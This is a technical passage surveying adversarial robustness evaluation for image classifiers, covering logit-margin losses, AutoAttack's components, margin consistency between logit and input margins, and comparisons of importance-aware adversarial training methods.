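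At margins of roughly 90 to 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero, and so does the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed vanishing gradients in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images. For the images that the network classified correctly, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective, but dividing the logits by a constant made it effective. The network was far from robust, since other attacks cut its accuracy from 81% to 40%.

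Training can produce such large logits unintentionally. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network to match another network's probabilities while dividing its logits by a "temperature", often 100, that is removed after training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Most of the distilled network's wrong-class probabilities rounded to zero in single precision, and so did the gradients that earlier attacks relied on.

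A targeted attack tries to make the network predict a chosen class. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that the cross-entropy gradient in such an attack vanishes late in the search, once the target class leads by a wide margin. The attack then stops strengthening the adversarial example, which matters if the attacker also wants it to fool a second network.

### Small margins and averaged gradients

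When the logits are close together, the gradient is large enough but may point in an unhelpful direction, because it gives the wrong classes similar weights. The ratio between the weights of two wrong classes is $e^{z_i - z_k}$. For logits of 1.0 and 0.8 it is $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2, so the stronger competitor gets only slightly more weight. Multiplying every logit by ten makes them 10 and 8 and raises the ratio to $e^2$, or about 7.4.

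This can change which way PGD moves a pixel. Suppose one wrong class has a logit of 1.0 and eight others have 0.8. Brightening a certain pixel moves the leading wrong class towards the true class at a rate of 5 and moves each of the other eight away at a rate of 1. If each of the eight has a weight of 1, the pixel's entry in the gradient is proportional to

$$1.22 \times 5 - 8 \times 1 = -1.9$$

PGD therefore darkens the pixel, and the leading wrong class falls further behind the correct one. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the decision boundary unchanged, but the same calculation then gives $7.39 \times 5 - 8 = 29$, so PGD brightens the pixel. Larger logits can help an attack by concentrating the gradient on one wrong class, until they become so large that rounding stops the attack from working.

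Concentrating on the competing class with the highest logit is not always best either, since the nearest decision boundary may belong to a class with a lower logit. But averaging over nine competing classes may not move the input towards any of their boundaries.

### A higher loss on a correct prediction

Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can end on a correctly classified point when there are adversarial examples within the budget. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, calculate how far the losses on correct and incorrect predictions overlap. With $K$ classes, the cross-entropy on a correctly classified point can get arbitrarily close to $\log K$ when all the logits are nearly equal. On a misclassified point it can be as low as about $\log 2$, when the true class's logit is just below that of one other class and the remaining logits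 are much lower.

For ten classes these limits are 2.30 and 0.69. Two points in the overlap might look like this:

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the true class | 0.1 | 0 |
| Other logits | nine at 0 | one at 0.1, eight at −10 |
| Prediction | correct | wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Logit margin | 0.1 | −0.1 |

If both points are within the budget, an attack that maximises cross-entropy selects A and may report a failure. The range of cross-entropy values that correctly classified and misclassified points can share widens with the number of classes, and its upper limit is 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With two classes, the upper and lower limits coincide and the problem disappears.

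The margin loss $-m$ changes sign exactly at the decision boundary, so if ties count as errors, every adversarial example has a higher margin loss than every correctly classified point. An attack that found the highest margin loss within the perturbation budget would therefore find an adversarial example whenever one exists. Real attacks can't guarantee this, because gradient steps can end in a local maximum.

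This advantage applies to a search around one image. Averages over many images are less reliable, even when the attack on each image is perfect. Suppose one network's highest margin loss within the budget is −0.01 on each of ten test images, so it is robust on all of them. A second network has 0.01 on nine images and −100 on the tenth. Its average is much lower, about −10, so it would rank as more robust, but its robust accuracy is only 10%. Le and colleagues prove that reversals this extreme are possible for cross-entropy and for a wide class of margin losses. Only a loss that counts errors, up to a positive factor and a constant for each class, always ranks networks by robust accuracy.

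### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner built their attack on the logit margin. For a target class $t$, they use

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

and look for the image that minimises its distance from the original plus $c \cdot f(x')$, where $c$ sets the balance between the two. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling once the target class has drawn level with the highest other logit. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target leads by $\kappa$.

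They chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on MNIST, with 1,000 attacks for each. When they picked target classes at random, the logit version succeeded every time. The same formula with probabilities in place of logits succeeded only 44% to 74% of the time, depending on how they kept the pixel values in range. Softmax is nearly flat when one class dominates, so early changes to the image barely affect the probabilities. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its adversarial examples were on average 20% to 27% farther from the original images.

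Later work runs PGD with an untargeted version, the margin loss $-m$. Its gradient is $\nabla_x(z_r - z_y)$, where $r$ is the wrong class with the highest logit. The weight on that class is 1 at every margin, so the gradient doesn't vanish as the margin grows or average over wrong classes with lower logits. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the gradient ten times longer but doesn't change the sign of any component.

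The loss also has weaknesses. Of the wrong classes, it uses only the one with the highest logit, which can change from one step to the next. One of its two terms can also have a much larger gradient than the other, a problem called imbalanced gradients. Croce and Hein point out that the loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

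### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. If $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits, their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{m}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

To see that rescaling leaves it unchanged, multiply every logit by a positive number $a$. The order of the logits stays the same, and the margin becomes $am$. So the new loss is

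$$-\frac{am}{a z_{(1)} - a z_{(3)}} = -\frac{am}{a\,(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})} = \mathrm{DLR}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit makes no difference either, because it cancels in both subtractions. With the first class true, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5 for the logits 5, 3 and 1, and −20/40 = −0.5 when they are multiplied by 10 to give 50, 30 and 10. The original and rescaled networks have the same loss at every input, so PGD gets the same gradients and takes the same steps on both, apart from rounding errors.

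On correctly classified points the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it is positive only on misclassified ones. Because of the division, an attack can raise the loss by lowering the third logit without narrowing the margin. In the earlier example with nine equal wrong logits, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss is −1 whatever the margin. The gradient there depends only on the difference between the second and third logits, so the attack's next step separates the logits of two wrong classes instead of lowering the true class's logit.

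Yu and colleagues test another way of removing the scale, which is to divide the logits by the current gap between the top two and then use cross-entropy. The margin that enters the softmax is then always 1. They compare the losses using the same 100-step version of PGD throughout. These are four of their CIFAR-10 results, as robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, with AutoAttack's result for reference:

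| Network | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 39.77% |
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.10% | 60.04% |
| MMA training (Ding and colleagues) | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 39.76% |

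The Carlini-Wagner loss beat cross-entropy on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks at this budget. The difference was less than three percentage points on 11 of those and 39 points on the other, which had vanishing gradients. Cross-entropy was slightly better on all five MNIST networks. Complete failures of cross-entropy therefore seem rare, at least among published defences, but they are large enough to make a fragile network look robust.

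Yu and colleagues found that rescaled cross-entropy gave a stronger attack than the plain version on all but one of the 30 networks they tested, and they credit this to smaller rounding errors. That explanation fits the first row well but is less convincing for the others, because dividing the logits by the margin also changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes. If the margin is 0.2, the division makes the logits five times larger and concentrates the gradient on the highest-scoring wrong class. Their comparison doesn't separate this effect from the reduction in rounding error.

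### What each part of AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$. At set intervals, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. The first attack runs APGD on cross-entropy. Croce and Hein kept this loss partly because it works best against defences that add randomness to the network. The randomness may undo a narrow misclassification on the next run, but cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the prediction has changed.

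The second attack runs APGD on a targeted DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator includes the fourth logit to prevent a zero gradient when the target is the third-ranked class. If the denominator were still $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$, the loss for that target would be −1 everywhere nearby.

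The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, as in the first-order estimate of distance. It also tries nine targets. Because it uses gradients of the logits, saturation in the softmax doesn't affect it. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that improve the attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

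Croce and Hein report robust accuracy after each attack separately. The fourth network below, by Xiao and colleagues, has outputs that jump as the input changes, which makes gradients a poor guide:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50.12% | 41.74% | 42.47% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
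| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The choice of loss hardly matters on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. On Ding and colleagues' network, targeting seems to matter more than the loss, because the untargeted DLR attack left accuracy at 50.26%, about the same as cross-entropy. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of the 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks compared. Some of its advantage may come from extra searching, since it made nine runs per image, against five for the untargeted version.

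Square Attack was the best single attack on the network by Xiao and colleagues, where FAB found no adversarial examples. It was also the best on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. Across all the deterministic networks they tested, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four attacks. The other three were behind by as much as 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

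In a separate comparison on 43 networks, Croce and Hein measured how much of the improvement over ordinary PGD comes from the loss. The best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 50.47% with DLR. Automatic step sizes left 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with DLR. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the step sizes did, though a few networks on which cross-entropy fails badly could account for much of the difference.

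AutoAttack still misses adversarial examples. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts against the network by Xiao and colleagues, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, less than half the figure AutoAttack gave on the full test set. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding the attack that fools the most additional images per step of computation. On 29 of 45 leading defences, these sets gave a lower robust accuracy than the best evaluation known at the time.

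## Measured correlations between margins and distances to the decision boundary

Testing one image with AutoAttack can take thousands of passes through the network, while computing its logit margin takes one. The margin would be a useful substitute if images with larger margins were also farther from the decision boundary. The proofs don't establish this, because the logits can change at different rates for different images. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore measured both the margin and the distance to the boundary on 47 networks trained to resist attacks. They used the top-two version of the logit margin, which can be computed without a label.

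### Margin consistency

They call a network margin-consistent if ordering inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ordering them by input margin. For every pair of inputs,

$$d(x_1) \leq d(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \leq m(x_2)$$

where $d$ is the input margin and $m$ is the top-two logit margin.

They prove that a network has this property exactly when its logit margin can be used to perfectly detect vulnerable inputs at every budget. The detector flags an input as vulnerable if its logit margin is at or below a threshold. An input is vulnerable if some change within the budget alters the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.

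If a network is margin-consistent, a logit margin threshold can separate the vulnerable images in a test set from the robust ones. The threshold is the logit margin of the vulnerable image farthest from the decision boundary. Every other vulnerable image is no farther from the boundary, so its logit margin is no larger and the detector flags it, while every robust image is farther away and has a logit margin above the threshold.

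Suppose the order is wrong for one pair. Image P is 0.02 from the boundary and has a logit margin of 3, while image Q is 0.05 from the boundary and has a logit margin of 1. At a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), P is vulnerable and Q is robust. Any threshold high enough to flag P also flags Q, so no threshold classifies both correctly at this budget. The same is true of any pair in the wrong order when the budget is between their distances.

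Measurements are needed to tell whether real networks are margin-consistent, because the theorem gives no reason to expect it. They are also needed for networks where ranking inputs by margin only roughly matches ranking them by distance to the decision boundary, which the theorem does not cover.

### How the measurements work

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated each input margin with FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest change needed to alter the prediction. They put no limit on the size of the change so FAB could reach the boundary from every image. For the main experiments, they used all 10,000 test images from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

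To compare the two orders they used Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. If $C$ is the number of pairs of images that the two margins put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

If three images lie at distances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 from the decision boundary and have logit margins of 1, 3 and 2, two of the three pairs have the same order by distance and by margin, and one doesn't, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 1/3. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is the average for unrelated orders, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

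Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a few more using standard adversarial training, TRADES and three other methods, two of them forms of logit pairing.

### Results

They also measured how well the logit margin detects vulnerable images. For each network, they set the threshold to catch 95% of the vulnerable images, then counted the robust images it flagged by mistake. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, except for networks trained to resist $\ell_2$ changes, where it was an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5.

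| Networks | Number | Kendall's $\tau$ | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all but two | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | 1 | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | 1 | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 images | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |

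For most networks, between 80% and 93% of pairs were in the same order under both margins. For the two exceptions, the figures were about 72% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even the better detectors make many mistakes. Among 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 robust images, a typical one that caught 950 of the vulnerable images would also wrongly flag about 200 of the robust ones. That may be accurate enough for choosing which images to attack or verify more thoroughly, as Ngnawé and colleagues suggest, but they do not claim that the detectors certify robustness.

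The correlation is also an imperfect guide to detection. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks had a $\tau$ of 0.74, but they wrongly flagged between 18% and 31% of robust images. Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of images equally, including pairs in which both are far from the boundary, whereas detection depends on the order of images whose distances fall on opposite sides of a given budget.

Networks with higher robust accuracy did not have higher correlations. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 68%, had a $\tau$ of 0.73, and the least robust, at 37%, had a $\tau$ of 0.75. On CIFAR-100, networks with robust accuracies of 19% and 39% both had a $\tau$ of 0.83.

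The results for vision transformers are mixed. These networks process an image as a set of patches that exchange information, whereas most of the other networks in these tests are convolutional and apply small filters across the image. Three of the CIFAR networks were XCiTs, a kind of vision transformer. Their correlations were 0.71 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100, within the range of the convolutional networks. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with convolutional first layers had the lowest correlation of the five networks (0.63) and the most false alarms (36%), but it was also the most accurate and most robust. One such network is too few to show that margins are less reliable for transformers in general.

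### Two networks trained to enlarge input margins

Both exceptions were models trained to increase distances in the input space. Ding and colleagues trained one with their MMA method. Xu and colleagues trained the other with Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which they designed after studying how the decision boundary moves during adversarial training.

They define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's input margin grows. At the closest boundary point $\hat{x}$, with true-class logit margin $m$ and network weights $\theta$, the speed is

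$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

where $\theta'$ is the rate at which training changes the weights. The numerator is the rate at which the weight update raises the logit margin at that boundary point. Dividing by the slope of the margin there converts this into a distance.

Xu and colleagues computed these speeds for one training batch on each of two partly trained networks. The boundary was moving towards 28.8% of the correctly classified images within 8/255 of it in one network, and 29.4% in the other. Adversarial training was making those images easier to attack, even though they were in the batch used to compute the update.

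DyART tries to prevent this by giving each image a cost based on its input margin $R$:

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The benefit of increasing a margin is greatest for the smallest margins, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly it falls as they grow. The cutoff $r_0$ avoids spending training effort on images already far from the boundary. Finding the closest boundary point with FAB takes too much computation for regular training, so DyART uses a "soft margin", a lower bound on the input margin.

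The resulting CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 64%, among the higher figures in the comparison, but its logit margins are poor predictors of distance to the decision boundary. A randomly chosen robust image has a larger logit margin than a randomly chosen vulnerable one about 83% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% for the networks with higher correlations. The false-alarm rate is also 83%, which suggests that some vulnerable images have very large logit margins, because the threshold must be high enough to catch them.

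One possible explanation is that both methods concentrate on points at or near the boundary, so training does less to make the logits at the original image reflect its distance from the boundary. But Ding and colleagues' $\ell_2$ network, which has the same architecture as their $\ell_\infty$ network, had a correlation of 0.66, so enlarging input margins doesn't always break the relationship. The architecture doesn't explain the DyART result either, because five other CIFAR-10 networks with that architecture had correlations between 0.73 and 0.78.

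These exceptions matter for training methods that choose images by their logit margins. According to *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the logit margin is commonly used to decide which images should receive adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues measured networks after training, but a selection method has to rank images during training, while the decision boundary is still changing.

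### Why the two margins might agree

A small Lipschitz constant sets only an upper limit on the logit margin at a given distance from the decision boundary, so it is not enough to explain why margins and distances correlate. If the logit gaps never change faster than 100 per unit of distance, an image 0.02 from the boundary can have a margin of at most 2, and one at 0.05 a margin of at most 5. Their actual margins could still be 1.5 and 0.5, in which case the image closer to the boundary would have the larger margin. Ngnawé and colleagues make this point about Lipschitz bounds in general.

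With a lower limit as well as an upper limit on the ratio of margin to distance, logit margins could reliably rank some pairs of images by their distance from the boundary. If every image's margin were between 50 and 100 times its distance, the margins would correctly order any two images whose distances differed by more than a factor of two. Closer limits would guarantee the correct order for more pairs.

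Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that robust networks come close to this because of how they represent images. All layers but the last convert an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer is a linear classifier that computes the logits from these features, so the exact distance formula for linear classifiers holds in feature space. If the weight vectors of every pair of classes are equally far apart, the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space is proportional to the logit margin, and both rank images in the same order.

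The other part of the explanation is that the earlier layers may be locally isometric, meaning they preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. An image's distance to the boundary in input space would then be proportional to its distance in feature space, which is proportional to the logit margin. The factor has to be about the same for all images. If it were 1 for some and 5 for others, ranking images by margin could give a different order from ranking them by distance, even though each neighbourhood kept its shape.

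They tested the equal-weights part by replacing the logit margin with the exact distance in feature space. Correlations typically rose by 0.02 or less. $\tau$ rose from 0.28 to 0.32 for Ding and colleagues' network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the DyART network. Unequal spacing therefore explains little of the failure in either network.

The evidence for isometry is less direct. They found that the input margin correlates with the distance between the features of an image and those of its nearest adversarial example, and that this feature distance correlates with the logit margin. These correlations fit the hypothesis, but they could also occur if the layers stretched distances by different amounts for different images. Measuring how much the amount of stretching varies between images would be a better test.

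A network's features can contain information about distance that its logits do not. For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the features, using FAB's distances for 5,000 training images (1,000 of which they kept for validation). They call its output a pseudo-margin:

| Network | $\tau$, logit margin | $\tau$, pseudo-margin | Wrongly flagged, logit margin | Wrongly flagged, pseudo-margin |
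|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.57 | 83% | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.62 | 83% | 33% |

The exact distance in feature space had barely helped with these networks, so the pseudo-margin must be using the features in some other way. It still performed worse on these networks than the plain logit margin did on most of the others. It also depends on FAB's distances being correct for its training images.

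Very long training might remove the agreement between margins and distances. After a network fits its training data perfectly, further training can push the features of all images in a class towards the same point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, the features would no longer show which images were closer to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues raise this risk but note that collapse is never quite complete in practice.

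Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to medical images in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*. They trained networks, including a large vision transformer, to identify five subtypes of lung cancer from 143 microscope slides, giving more weight in training to slides with small logit margins. They reported Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they describe as measures of alignment between features and logits. These correlations don't cover the step from image to features, so they don't show that the margin tracked distances in the original images, and they don't replicate the CIFAR results.

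### Distances estimated by an attack

Each distance in the CIFAR and ImageNet results is an upper bound. Xu and colleagues found that FAB reliably reached a locally closest boundary point if it ran for long enough, but another part of the boundary may be closer.

As a check, Ngnawé and colleagues compared two estimates of robust accuracy at 8/255: the share of images that a network classified correctly and FAB placed farther than 8/255 from the boundary, and the network's accuracy under AutoAttack. The estimates differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, so a large failure of FAB at that distance is unlikely. The comparison gives little evidence about whether FAB correctly orders images on the same side of the budget, and AutoAttack is not fully independent of FAB because it includes a version of it.

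Their data also suggest that FAB sometimes overshoots the boundary. At the nearest boundary point the top two logits tie, so an adversarial example found there should have a logit margin close to zero. On most of the networks, 99% of FAB's examples had margins below 0.2. On four CIFAR-10 networks, however, at least 1% had margins of 0.6 or more (1.64 or more on one of them). For each such example, a closer boundary point must lie on the straight line back to the original image.

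Random errors in the distances would lower the correlation, while errors that grew with the logit margin would raise it. Exact solvers could measure these errors on small networks. On a network that masks its gradients, FAB's distances could be so wrong that the correlation would mean very little.

### Prediction flips under mild changes

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied how logit margins relate to non-adversarial image changes, which are not optimised to fool the network. They rotated each image by two degrees, raised its brightness or contrast by 10%, added faint noise, blurred it slightly or compressed it as a JPEG. The main experiments used 28 combinations of network and dataset with three random seeds each, or 84 runs. In each run, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last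 layer.

The predictions that flipped were mostly those with small margins. Across combinations, Spearman's rank correlation between an image's logit margin and the share of the six changes that left its prediction intact was between 0.40 and 0.68. These figures are not directly comparable with values of Kendall's $\tau$. Most predictions did not flip under most changes, so many images had tied scores.

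Their explanation starts from an inequality similar to the one behind the Lipschitz guarantee. If a change moves the list of logits by a vector $\Delta$, it can flip the prediction only if

$$m(x) \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

The changes moved the logits by an amount almost unrelated to the margin, so the images with small margins were the ones that changed class. Local isometry would have a similar effect, although the evidence here concerns mild changes, not the worst change within a perturbation budget.

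The same inequality gives a guarantee that takes little computation. Kalita and Singh applied all six changes to 1,000 unlabelled images, computed $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest movement of the logits for each, and set a threshold that about 95% of these values did not exceed. They then certified a new image if its logit margin was above the threshold. For images drawn from the same source, the chance that an image is certified and its prediction then flips is at most 5%. The measured rate was 0.02% on average and 0.3% in the worst run. The method certified 23% of images on average, ranging from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10. The certificate doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness, because an attacker isn't limited to the six changes.

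*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) describes a related pattern in vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. Random noise steadily reduced the models' margins, even on images where the prediction did not change. This too is evidence about random changes rather than attacks.

### Images that an attacker has already changed

Ngnawé and colleagues measured their correlations on ordinary test images. They also found that the logit margins of FAB's adversarial examples were well below the detection thresholds, so the detector would have flagged these examples. But FAB searches for points just past the decision boundary, where the margin is small. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can move the image further past the boundary until the wrong class has a large lead. Ngnawé and colleagues leave examples designed to avoid detection for future work.

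In a separate experiment, Kalita and Singh used PGD to attack 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks and tried to tell attacked images from clean ones by the probability of the predicted class. Low confidence was a poor sign of an attack. At a budget of 2/255, a random clean image had a higher probability than a random attacked one only 37% of the time, and at 8/255 only 2% of the time. Since a probability close to 1 requires a large logit margin, a rule that accepted images with large margins would have accepted many of the attacked ones.

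These networks were not very robust. On four of them, a stronger run of the attack changed 98% of predictions at 4/255. Adversarial training may make it harder to reach such high confidence in the wrong class, so the figures could be less extreme for the networks in the margin-consistency experiments. Either way, a correlation measured on clean images doesn't show that a large margin indicates safety on an image that may already have been attacked.

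### Ranking images and ranking networks

A high correlation also does not make logit margins comparable between networks. The threshold that identified 95% of vulnerable images was 1.20 on one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 on another with the same basic ResNet-18 design. An image with a margin of 5 would be classified as robust on the first network and as vulnerable on the second. The second network was less robust, at 37% against 51%.

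Kendall's $\tau$ cannot detect such differences because it uses only the order of the images. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves $\tau$ unchanged. Halving every input margin would also leave it unchanged, even though many more images would then fall within an attacker's budget.

The ordering of images can be much the same across networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compares which of 500 images survive AutoAttack on different networks. Among 16 successfully trained networks, the average Kendall correlation between pairs was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for a baseline that reflected only how difficult the unattacked images were. One of the strongest variants (50.67% robust accuracy) had much the same ordering as the others.

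Part of the correlation between logit margins and distances may also reflect how difficult each image is. A blurry or unusual picture could have a small logit margin and lie close to the boundary in almost any network. A stricter test would check whether the logit margin still predicts distance among images of similar difficulty.

Logit margins can be used to estimate a network's robust accuracy, but only with a threshold fitted to that network. Ngnawé and colleagues attack a small random sample of the test images, choose the margin threshold that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy, and then count the correctly classified images in the whole test set whose margins exceed it. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for all but two networks, for which the estimates were poor. Using the share of 300 random images that survived the attack as the estimate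 would give an average sampling error of around two points, so the margins may add little at that sample size.

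## Comparisons of training methods by their margins

A margin threshold that works for one network can be wrong for another, so comparing training methods by the size of their margins is risky. Kanai and colleagues made such a comparison to explain why several forms of adversarial training do well against PGD but badly against AutoAttack. They call these methods importance-aware because each gives more influence to training images that it estimates to be near the decision boundary. Adversarial training needs more data and larger networks than ordinary training, so these methods were meant to focus a network's limited capacity on the images whose classification an attacker could most easily change.

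### Four measures of closeness to the boundary

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, 2021) counts attack steps. PGD attacks each training image, and $\kappa$ is the number of steps it takes before the network misclassifies the image. If PGD runs for up to $T$ steps, the image's weight in the training loss is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\left(1 - \tfrac{2\kappa}{T}\right)\right)\right)$$

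Kanai and colleagues used $T = 10$ and $\lambda = 3$, so the expression inside the tanh is $8 - \kappa$. An image that PGD fools within six steps has a weight of at least 0.98, one that takes eight steps has 0.5, and one that takes all ten has 0.018. For the first 50 passes through the training data, every image had the same weight.

MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning, 2021) sets each image's weight from the probability margin on the attacked image, which is the true class's probability minus the largest other probability. With the settings Kanai and colleagues used, the weight is 0.99 when this margin is zero, 0.5 when it is 0.5 and 0.007 when it is 1. Both GAIRAT and MAIL divide the weights by their total, so raising the weight of some images lowers the weight of the rest.

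MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training, 2020) includes a loss term that penalises differences between the network's predictions on the original and the attacked image. It multiplies this penalty by one minus the probability that the network assigns to the true class on the original image, so the factor is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and 0.7 when it is 0.3.

MMA estimates the input margin itself. Ding and colleagues run PGD with a fixed budget, then search along the line through the original and attacked images for the point where the prediction changes. Training lowers the cross-entropy at that point. Images farther from the boundary than a chosen maximum contribute nothing to this part of the loss, and the network trains on misclassified images in their original form. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the logit margin loss at the nearest boundary point with a suitable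 step also moves the boundary away from the image.

MMA gives each image its own perturbation size rather than its own weight. Ding and colleagues argue that a single budget suits few images. Adversarial training increases only a lower bound on an image's input margin if the budget is smaller than that margin, and only an upper bound if the budget is larger. In Kanai and colleagues' experiments, the maximum distance was 0.1255, or about 32/255, four times the usual budget.

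The search for the boundary point uses a smoothed loss, because the strongest rival class can change suddenly and make the gradient of the exact logit margin loss unstable. The smoothed version is

$$\log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k(x)} - z_y(x)$$

The approximate loss is never smaller than the exact loss, and with ten classes it is larger by at most $\log 9$, or about 2.2. It therefore reaches zero no later than the exact loss does, so a perfect search would never overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. The actual search follows only one direction, so it can overestimate that distance.

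### Better under PGD, worse under AutoAttack

Kanai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each method, including their own, SOVR, and averaged the results. All the attacks below had a budget of 8/255. One of them, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points instead of computing it.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | SPSA | AutoAttack |
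|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| MART | 54.0% | 48.7% | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| MAIL | 55.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| GAIRAT | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| MMA | 51.6% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 37.2% |
| SOVR | 50.9% | 51.5% | 57.7% | 49.4% |

GAIRAT leads ordinary adversarial training by almost ten percentage points under 100-step PGD but trails it by ten under AutoAttack. MAIL and MART also do better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD and worse under AutoAttack. MMA is slightly behind under 100-step PGD, but on SVHN it leads by 65.0% to 50.6% under PGD and trails by 41.0% to 45.6% under AutoAttack.

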